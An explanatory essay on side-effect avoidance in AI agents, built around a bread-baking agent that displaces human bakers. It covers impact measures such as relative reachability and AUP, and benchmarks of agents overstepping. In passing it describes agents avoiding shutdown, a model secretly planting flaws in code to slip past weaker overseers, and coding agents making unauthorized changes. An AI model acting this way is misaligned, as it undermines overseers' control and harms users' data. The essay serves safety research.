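# Side-effect avoidance in AI agents: should a system weigh the harm its task does to others?

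## The bread-baking agent and three kinds of harm

Side-effect avoidance is a research problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from doing harm. It concerns agents, which are AI systems that choose actions over time to carry out a task. A designer can usually tell an agent what to achieve but cannot list everything it should leave alone, so the agent may do damage while completing its task. The standard examples are accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. But people can also lose a great deal because an agent does its task well, and it is far less clear whether an agent should weigh these losses.

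Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to bake and sell bread. The agent pays for its flour, keeps its kitchen clean and breaks no law. Its bread is as good as any in town, and cheaper. Soon every human baker in town has gone out of business. No part of the system has malfunctioned, and the owner got exactly what they asked for. Should the agent have given any weight to the bakers' losses when it chose what to do?

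The owner is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for. Everyone else the agent's actions affect is a bystander. The bakers are bystanders, and so are the customers, though this is easy to forget because they gain.

Baking bread stands in for any work an agent might take over, and the case is more realistic than it was a few years ago. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a chapter for a handbook on the economics of advanced AI, considers a coming decade in which agents across the economy plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little human oversight.

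### The town in numbers

Suppose the town has ten bakers. Each baker sells 100 loaves a day at 4 coins a loaf and spends 2 coins making each one, so earns 200 coins a day. The best other job open to a baker pays 120 coins a day. The agent makes a loaf for 1 coin, sells it for 2.50 and takes all 1,000 daily sales.

| Coins a day | Before the agent | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending on bread | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 gained |
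| Owner's profit | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 gained |
| Ten bakers' income, if they find other work | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 lost |
| Ten bakers' income, if they do not | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 lost |

The gains of 3,000 coins exceed the losses by 2,200 if the bakers find other work and by 1,000 if they do not. The figures assume the town eats no more bread when bread gets cheaper. They leave out the millers who supplied the old bakeries and what giving up the trade means to a baker.

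The bakers close instead of cutting their prices because they can earn more elsewhere. A baker who matched the agent's price of 2.50 coins would keep half a coin on each loaf and earn at most 50 coins a day, while the other job pays 120. Baking pays better than that job only if a loaf sells for more than 3.20. A baker with no other job might keep baking for the 50 coins, but the agent could undercut that baker too, without any trickery, because it would still make money at just under 2 coins a loaf, which is less than a baker spends to make one.

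### States, rewards and values

Research on side effects borrows most of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a method of training agents with numerical rewards. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, set out the usual framework, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state, which is a description of how things stand, and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on:

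V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and so on. E is the average over random outcomes, and γ (gamma), a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the bakery, the state might include the loaves on the shelf, the price of flour and which of the ten other bakeries are open. Actions might include lighting the oven or changing a price. If the reward is the day's profit and the agent makes 1,500 a day once it has the whole market, then with γ at 0.9, having the whole market is worth 1,500 / (1 − 0.9), or 15,000. The state includes the other bakers because the agent may need to know who is open, but the reward includes only the agent's profit. Two futures with the same profits therefore have the same value, even if all ten bakers thrive in one and none has work in the other.

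Leike and colleagues added another score, the performance function, which the agent never observes and which captures what the designers want. When the reward and the performance function differ, they call this a specification problem. The agent does well on the score it receives and badly on the one that matters. In the puzzle about the bakers, everyone agrees that the agent's reward omits them, but people disagree about whether the correct performance function would include them. The framework works equally well with either answer.

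Many current agents get their tasks in words and work without an explicit reward function. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the common type as a large language model that takes instructions, plus software that runs it in a loop, starting with a plan for the task. An instruction like "bake bread and sell it" leaves out any effect on the bakers, just as a profit figure does.

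### The vase and the frame problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the field's standard example of a side effect. A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Because the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect assigns zero value to everything else, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

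Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, defined a side effect in *AI Safety* (2018) as a disruption of the agent's environment "that is unnecessary for achieving its objective". The rest of the discussion depends on this definition. The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could easily have gone around it, but the eggs a cooking robot breaks to make an omelette are not, because the task requires breaking them.

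The trouble with listing every vase resembles an older puzzle, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. McCarthy's note *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) describes it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example. A program has one rule that painting an object sets its colour and another that moving an object sets its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because no rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

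A programmer can add that rule, and another for painting and position, but the number of such rules is roughly the number of actions times the number of properties. Thirty actions and a thousand properties need about 30,000 rules. Logicians eventually dealt with this by formalizing a default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. A wider problem remains open, because nobody has a general account of how a machine could tell which of countless facts are relevant to its task. For example, a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard also moves any spoon resting in the cup and exposes a patch of shelf. The exposed shelf matters if the robot's job is to clean the cupboard, but not if its job is to make tea.

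Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call side-effect avoidance a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and no designer can penalize all the bad ones by name. The resemblance is only partial, since McCarthy's program had to work out what would stay the same, while the robot in the room needs to know what should. A robot could predict perfectly that the vase will break and break it anyway. Still, the logicians' default suggests making an agent leave things as they are unless the task calls for a change, and researchers have proposed penalties on an agent's "impact" to do this. They also have a practical motive. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper of Krakovna's, warns that without some general method AI systems will stay confined to narrow domains where a designer can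 write down everything the agent should not do.

An agent that leaves things alone by default still needs a decision about what counts as a thing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so that switching off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. The example is deliberately silly, but the same problem arises in the town. There are still 1,000 loaves a day on tables, so the agent has changed nothing by that count, but the number of open bakeries has fallen from ten to zero. Which count is right depends on what people care about.

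In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, Krakovna conceded that a measure of impact that ignores human values probably cannot also be useful. One example in the interview, from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but if it is special in some way, the spill may be a serious loss, even though the physical event looks much the same.

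### Smoke, sabotage and cheaper bread

An agent that bakes bread can harm its neighbours in very different ways. For example, it might put its oven under a window and fill the flat upstairs with smoke. This is by-product harm, which comes from the way the agent does the task and which another method would have avoided. With a chimney, the agent could bake the same bread without smoking out the flat. The smoke is clearly a side effect in Krakovna's sense, like the broken vase.

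Now suppose the agent puts sand in a rival's oven motor. Here the harm is a means, because the plan works only if the rival cannot bake. Low prices can also use harm as a means. At 0.80 coins per loaf the agent would lose 200 coins a day on 1,000 sales, which makes sense only if the losses drive the bakers out and let it charge 6 coins afterwards. At 2.50 coins it makes money on every loaf, whether or not any baker closes. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a simulation of a labour market for AI agents, draws the same distinction. The strategic skills it identifies are useful for legitimate business but could also be used to game reputations or to underbid rivals until they leave. The simulation did not examine those abuses in depth, but it did find that a few agents with high reputations can come to dominate a market when nothing restrains them. The market is stylized, but the finding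 suggests that one seller can end up with most of the work without foul play.

Krakovna's definition handles sabotage less well than smoke. In the town as described, the agent can outsell everyone honestly, so the sand is unnecessary and counts as a side effect. But suppose a clumsy agent spends 5 coins making each loaf. It can't sell bread at a profit while ten bakers charge 4, and wrecking their ovens may be the only way to reach its objective. Read literally, the definition would then class the wrecked ovens with the broken eggs, as necessary effects. Nobody would accept that as permission to wreck them, so an effect can be unacceptable without being a side effect. This matters for the bakers as well.

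In the original story, the bakers suffer displacement, which is loss to people who did the work before, because the agent does it well and by fair means. The agent does not use their loss, since it would sell just as many loaves if all ten bakers inherited money on the day they closed. But nothing like a chimney would prevent the loss either. As long as the town eats 1,000 loaves a day, every loaf the agent sells is one that somebody else does not, whatever oven or recipe it uses. Displacement therefore follows from doing the task at all, so under the definition it falls in the same category as the eggs.

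That conclusion is a little hasty because it depends on how one describes the task. "Bake bread and sell it" does not require the agent to sell all the bread in town. It could charge 4 coins like everyone else and take an eleventh of the market, about 91 loaves a day. The owner would make roughly 273 coins, and each baker would earn about 182 and stay open. The ten closures were therefore unnecessary for this modest version of the task, though they were necessary if the task was to "earn as much as this shop can".

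The vase example has the same ambiguity, since a robot whose objective is to cross in the shortest possible time has to go through the vase. Breaking it still counts as unnecessary because, in Krakovna's explanation, the robot could *easily* have gone around it, which would add only a few seconds. The agent's restraint would cost the owner about 1,227 coins a day and the customers 1,500. It would spare the bakers about 618 coins a day if they could otherwise have found other work, or about 1,818 if they could not. If "unnecessary" means "avoidable with little loss to the task", displacement on this scale falls outside the definition because the loss from avoiding it is large. A milder case, in which a slightly higher price kept several bakeries open, might fall inside it.

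The reasons researchers give for avoiding side effects do not easily apply here either. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the world already tends to reflect human preferences, so a random disturbance will more often make it worse than better. But the change in the town consists of a thousand purchases a day, each of which a customer preferred to the alternative, so it is not random. Turner and colleagues argue that a factory robot should not break equipment because doing so makes it harder to achieve the true objective later, once the designers have corrected their mistakes. Their sketch of that objective includes not spilling the paint, not breaking the conveyor belt and not injuring workers. A rival factory's lost orders would seem out of place on that list. Similarly, the closure of a bakery across the street does not make the owner's goals harder to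 achieve, and it may well help.

Partly for this reason, research on side effects developed without much attention to displacement. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents, in which a system produces harmful results that its designer did not expect, and its introduction mentions the economic effects of AI as a worthy but separate subject. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *Position* that AI safety as a whole concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk and overlooks what AI does to people's livelihoods. Their remedy is to support workers through the transition, which is a job for governments and firms and does not imply that a baking agent should hold back.

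Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives a stronger reason to keep considering displacement. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) argues that people could lose control of their future to more capable agents by familiar routes, such as being worse workers, worse investors and less persuasive speakers. Grace grants that job losses alone would probably be a huge upheaval and not the end of humanity, and the argument concerns agents with goals of their own, which the baking agent need not have. But it still matters for the town's bakers, whose loss is only 800 coins a day because other work is available at 120. If agents are taking that work too, the loss rises towards 2,000.

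*Concrete Problems* also includes a remark that supports the opposite conclusion from its examples. Amodei and colleagues write that avoiding side effects is a proxy for what people really care about, which is avoiding negative externalities, the costs a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to prevent it, and the real aim is that an agent's actions should not harm the interests of others. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether the task requires the harm, and the bakers' 800 coins count from the start. An economist would object, because economics distinguishes losses that reach people only through prices from losses like the smoke in the flat upstairs.

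## How impact measures work

To protect other people's interests directly, an agent would have to know what those interests are. Most research on side effects has tried to do without that knowledge. Its main tool is the impact measure, a formula that scores how much an agent has changed the world, regardless of who gains or loses. The designer subtracts the score from the agent's reward, so a change is worth making only if it adds more to the task reward than it adds to the score.

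Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the form that these proposals share:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s; s′)

The agent's action leads to state s. The baseline s′ is the state the world would be in under an imagined alternative, usually one in which the agent does nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between s and s′ as a number, and λ (lambda) is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of that difference.

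A designer could instead forbid all irreversible actions, but then the agent could never make an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. With a penalty, the task reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs but not the penalty for breaking the vase. The penalty weight λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid a given amount of damage.

### Three baselines

Suppose an agent has to cross a sushi restaurant on an unrelated errand while a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. To measure its impact, the agent must choose a baseline to compare the world with.

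An impact measure that uses the starting state as its baseline, the obvious choice, also penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Suppose a sushi dish is moving along a belt toward a customer who will eat it. Eating it can't be reversed, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Doing nothing means taking a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The customer would eat the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to touch it. This baseline can cause a different problem called offsetting, in which an agent completes its task and then undoes the good it did.

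The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world after each action with the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is therefore penalized for each change once, when it makes the change. On its own, this comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent sets a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it falls off the end, it would fall even if the agent skipped its latest action. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates what would follow from both states if it did nothing more. The vase breaks in one simulation and survives in the other, so the agent is penalized when it sets the vase down.

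Doing nothing isn't always harmless, though. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it stopped acting, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option.

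*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a subtler failure. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, which it must do to get to the shop. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by going back to close the door. For this reason Krakovna's group, which had favoured the stepwise version in the earlier paper, went back to using inaction from the start as the baseline.

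Neither version defines "doing nothing" for an agent that has no off position. The future-tasks paper assumes that someone supplies a baseline, but adds that it need not be a safe or sensible course of action. The baseline only filters out effects the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly says that baselines across this literature are references for measuring impact, not standards for judging an agent's performance.

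### A world where the agent was never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with very powerful systems. An AI told to make paperclips could satisfy the instruction by taking over the Earth's industry. Adding safety clauses one at a time ("and don't kill anyone") becomes harder as the system's influence grows, so they proposed a general restriction on impact instead:

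U = u − μR

U is what the AI maximizes, u is its score on the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ has the same role as λ. The score u is capped at a level the AI can easily get close to, but R has no cap. Otherwise, the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous number of paperclips.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline a world in which the AI was never turned on. In its thought experiment, the AI's start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If the signal gets through, the AI should leave the world looking much the same as it would if the signal had been blocked.

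No two such worlds match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein compare them over coarse variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these, varied enough that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. If V is the full list of values in a possible world, the penalty is the largest difference in probability that the AI's presence makes to any such list:

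R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Suppose the measure tracks only one variable, whether the Shanghai index closes above a certain level, and the chance of this is 50% with the AI off. An AI that raises the chance to 50.1% has an impact of 0.001. An AI that takes over the exchange and raises the chance to 99% has an impact of 0.49.

They also sketched a version that uses goals, in the form of a large set of utility functions that each score possible worlds by a different standard. It measures how much the expected score under each function changes when one learns that the AI is on. If none of the scores changes much, the impact is low. AUP, which came a few years later, uses a similar idea.

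R is hard to compute in practice because an AI would have to forecast a vast number of variables in two different worlds. Later measures use quantities that a learning agent can at least estimate from its own experience.

### What the agent can still reach

Relative reachability starts from the idea that a broken vase closes off options. There are states of the room that include a whole vase, and after the accident the agent cannot get to any of them. Krakovna and colleagues define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

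reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all the policies it might follow. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state the agent can never reach scores 0. If γ is 1, the score depends only on whether the agent can reach the state.

The simplest penalty built on this is 1 − reach(s, s′), the unreachability of the baseline. Its defect is that it hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. An agent that has to crack an egg has no further reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen. Relative reachability therefore looks at every state x and averages the losses:

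d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

|S| is the number of states. The "max" with zero means that only decreases count, so the agent pays nothing for making a state easier to reach.

A room small enough to work out by hand shows how the parts fit together. It has six squares:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | start | vase | goal |
| **Bottom row** | floor | floor | floor |

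The agent breaks the vase by stepping onto its square. The agent can be on any of the other five squares while the vase is whole and on any of the six once the vase is broken, which makes 11 states. Reaching the goal adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The agent scores 8 by going straight through the vase in two steps and 6 by going around it in four, so without an impact penalty it goes through.

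With a relative reachability penalty, using the stepwise baseline and γ = 1, the agent goes around the vase if λ is 10. It can reach all 11 states from the start, but only the six with a broken vase after breaking it, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. Going around incurs no penalty because the agent can always walk back. The direct route is therefore worth 8 − 4.5, or about 3.5, which is less than the 6 for going around. Any λ above 4.4 has the same effect.

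Now suppose a wall closes off the bottom row, so that the vase blocks the only way through. There are now five states, two with a whole vase and three with a broken one. At the start, the agent can reach four of them, since it cannot get past the vase without breaking it. Once the vase is broken, it can reach three. The deviation is therefore 1/5, and the penalty is 2. The direct route is worth 6 and staying put is worth 0, so the agent breaks the vase.

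### Goals the agent does not have

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, or AUP. They replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue. The agent asks how well it *could* pursue each of them, and it pays for actions that change the answer. In the averaged form that Turner's group used a year later, the agent's reward is:

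R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward and ∅ is the no-op. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The average is over all the auxiliary goals.

An example in the six-square room uses two auxiliary goals and a γ of 0.9. One goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 for each step that the agent stands on the start square. If the agent does nothing, each goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Stepping onto the vase breaks it, which cuts the first goal's value to 1 because the agent collects only one last reward. The second goal's value falls only to 9.1, because the agent misses one reward and then walks back. The average change, on which AUP bases its penalty, is 4.95. An ordinary move, such as stepping down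 to the bottom row, leaves the first goal at 10 and cuts the second to 9.1, so the average change is only 0.45 and the penalty is much smaller.

Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes increases in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues included increases to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch an agent off to correct a mistake. If it avoids shutdown, it will be far more able to pursue almost any goal than it would be when off. A measure that counts only decreases would not penalize this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every change can also hinder changes that people want.

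The 2019 experiments tested this reasoning in five gridworlds, small rooms made of squares like the one above. An agent that used AUP and could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline, failed the shutdown test and a test for offsetting. A version of AUP that counted only decreases also failed the shutdown test. The computer generated the auxiliary goals at random, so they contained no information about crates or people. Surprisingly, five of them were enough in the room where the agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner. Turner and colleagues suggest that damage tends to affect many goals at once. This explanation is reasonable for a crate in a corner, where the lost options are the agent's own.

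### Tasks that might come next

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives a reason for caring about options in the first place. The principal may want the agent to do something else in the same room later, such as put flowers in the vase. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for the future tasks it could still complete:

extra reward = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the chance that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do it from state s. β sets the importance of future tasks, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The paper treats reaching any given state as a possible task and makes all these tasks equally likely.

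In the small room this means 11 tasks. Without discounting, an agent that finishes with the vase whole could do all of them, and one that finishes with it broken could do only six. The difference is 5/11 of the tasks, the same number that relative reachability gave.

Without a baseline, this reward would lead the agent to interfere with the sushi, since a future task might involve the dish. By the paper's definition, the agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy would earn it more than the baseline policy. To remove that incentive, the paper replaces Vᵢ(s) with a value that also depends on the baseline state. In a world without chance, this value is the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), so the agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would have become impossible anyway. The paper proves, only for worlds without chance, that the corrected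 reward removes the incentive to interfere and gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

### The sushi test and the box test

Krakovna and colleagues also tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure in gridworlds. Their agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

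In the sushi room, the agent earned 50 for reaching a goal, which it could reach just as quickly with or without touching the dish. With no penalty, it scored 0.8. With relative reachability or AUP measured from the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, worse than with no penalty. With either of the inaction baselines, it scored close to 1 under both measures.

In the box room, the agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would stay for good, and a slightly longer route left it against a wall. Neither route allowed an exact return to the start, so simple unreachability gave both the same penalty, and the agent scored 0 with every baseline. Relative reachability and AUP, which are sensitive to how many options the agent has lost, scored close to 1.

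These results are clear, but for each penalty the researchers tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on the hidden performance function. The experiments therefore show only that a good setting exists. A designer who could choose λ this way would already have a good measure of what people wanted, and so would have less need for an impact penalty.

The later future-tasks experiments produced a similar pattern. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. It also avoided damage in the vase and box rooms. But the exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the calculation still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

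### A larger test

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to avoid relying on hand-made rooms that each contain one trap. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die by fixed rules. An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. Small disturbances can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for clearing away red cells. Fragile green patterns often lie nearby, but they don't affect its reward. At the end, the side-effect score compares the green cells with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

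In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

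| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Clear red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 111% | 39% |

The last row is the most impressive result because a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the starting state, failed there. It worked well on still boards, causing fewer side effects than AUP on two of the three. But when cells grew at random, the agent wandered and usually got no reward.

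AUP was also quite sensitive to its settings. In separate runs on the first task, the agent earned a reward of 30.9 with a final λ of 0.1, 12.1 with 0.5, and nothing with 5, because it stopped moving. With eight auxiliary goals instead of one, it earned only 0.2, although more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues said this surprised them. They also scored the agents on the agents' training boards, so the main figures don't show how AUP would perform on new ones.

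### Letting λ adjust itself

Researchers still use these parts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for instance, combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on negative changes only. Overman and Bayati made the larger advance in May 2026 with *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They generalized AUP so that it no longer needs auxiliary goals, and they stopped treating λ as a fixed number.

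Their setting is oversight, in which weaker but trustworthy systems supervise a stronger one. The strong agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. One of the options is always a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to someone else. A panel of overseers then scores every option. An overseer could be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that produces a number. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

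U(s, a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The sum has the same shape as AUP's penalty, with overseers' opinions in place of the agent's own prospects. After each decision the system learns the loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the outcome was, and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of bad outcomes that the user will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a bad outcome with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and a clean one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 clean decisions to cancel one bad one, so λ stays level when one decision in 20 goes wrong, which is the 5% the user asked for.

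This gives a guarantee. If bad outcomes come more often than α allows, λ keeps rising. Eventually it reaches a threshold, λ̄, beyond which the penalty outweighs any advantage and the agent always chooses the baseline action. By assumption that action causes no loss, so λ can't climb much further. Adding up the updates over T decisions gives

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ. The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

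Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A strong model wrote three solutions to each problem, with different amounts of effort, and in half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed each solution after seeing only a few files from the project. The baseline was the solution written with the least effort, which never had a planted flaw. Always choosing the most thorough solution solved 29.0% of the problems but let through a flawed solution 55.0% of the time. Always choosing the baseline solved 12.0% and let through no flawed solutions. When the target was to let through flawed solutions at most 5% of the time, the method did so 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems. With a target of 25%, it let through flawed solutions 21.0% of the time and solved 19.7% of the problems.

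The method controls bad outcomes well, but at a large loss in performance. At the 5% setting, the agent recovered only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the most cautious policy from the least. The loss was much smaller in a text adventure game where players can lie, steal and betray. A target of 15% cut avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, with no clear loss of reward. In that game, behaving well often went along with scoring well.

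The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Some baseline action must do no harm, and the overseers must score every other action differently from it. Someone must also observe the loss after each decision, although the method tolerates some noise and delay. The method controls an average, so it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. The assumption about the loss matters most for side effects, because the method limits only the harms that its loss function counts, whereas impact measures were attractive because nobody had to list the harms in advance.

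### Tests of language-model agents

Recent tests of agents built on language models mostly check whether the user authorized each change, rather than comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized, and any other change counted as collateral damage. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about the same problem. Unauthorized changes occurred in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Rates by model ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models than these two are now available.

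Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward "Alice's email" when there were two. The models had been told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs did something unauthorized. Telling three of the models to confirm before making changes cut the damage by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. Raising λ involves a similar tradeoff between caution and task completion, although this method has no λ.

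Coding agents show similar behaviour. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials of harmless requests, such as tidying up a folder that also holds the only copy of some passwords. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch. When the researchers removed only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios. The software around the model also made a large difference. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while three less restrictive products did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. *SNARE* (2026) followed up with 10,000 runs, using adaptive scenarios instead of ones fixed in advance.

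*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines smaller side effects, such as unrequested edits and extra files. One agent running GPT-5 altered the written description of a function in 50.5% of code-writing tasks, though it was only supposed to fill in the code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 2.2%. Do and colleagues attribute such failures to poor control over tools rather than a lack of knowledge. Giving agents both guidelines and purpose-built tools reduced misbehaviour by 52% for one agent and 32% for another.

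A list of authorized changes is much easier to check than a comparison with an imaginary world, and it suits email and code well. But the baking agent would pass this check, since its owner approved of every loaf it sold. An impact penalty makes no exception for what the owner approved, so it could penalize the agent for the closed bakeries.

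## What an impact penalty does about the bakers

An impact penalty might well stop the agent from taking the whole bread market, but for reasons that have little to do with the bakers. AUP and relative reachability both measure what the agent can do, so what happens to the bakers affects the penalty only if it changes the agent's own options.

### The agent's gain

Suppose the designer gives the baking agent three auxiliary goals for AUP, each worth 10 to the agent if it does nothing. Winning the market brings in money that would help with one of these goals, so its value rises to 14. The other two stay at 10. If the whole takeover counts as one action, the average change is

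(|14 − 10| + |10 − 10| + |10 − 10|) / 3 = 4/3

The agent's reward falls by λ times this amount. In the original version of AUP, Turner and colleagues added up the changes and divided by the total value of the goals under inaction, which gives 4/30. Either way, the whole penalty comes from the agent's gain, and the bakers' incomes are not part of the calculation. If the town council paid each baker 80 coins a day, enough to cover the difference between baking and the next best job, the penalty would still be 4/3.

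The penalty can also disappear even though the bakers lose just as much. Suppose the takings go straight into an account the agent can't touch, and running the only bakery in town gives it no other advantage. All three goals stay at 10, so the agent incurs no penalty for closing ten bakeries.

This is less of a defect if AUP is meant for a different purpose. In a comment on Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published under the name Vika, 2020), Turner separated two purposes of impact measures: stopping an AI from seeking catastrophic amounts of power, and preventing unwanted side effects such as broken vases. Turner cared mostly about power, and granted that some effects are too distant from the agent to show up as lost options. For example, AUP would miss a vase that broke on the other side of the planet. The bakers are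 across the street, but their incomes have just as little bearing on anything the agent might want to do.

Even an auxiliary goal that gave a point for every open bakery would not help much. Its value measures how many bakeries the agent *could* get open if it tried, and the agent might be able to reopen them all by shutting its own shop.

### Closed, but not for good

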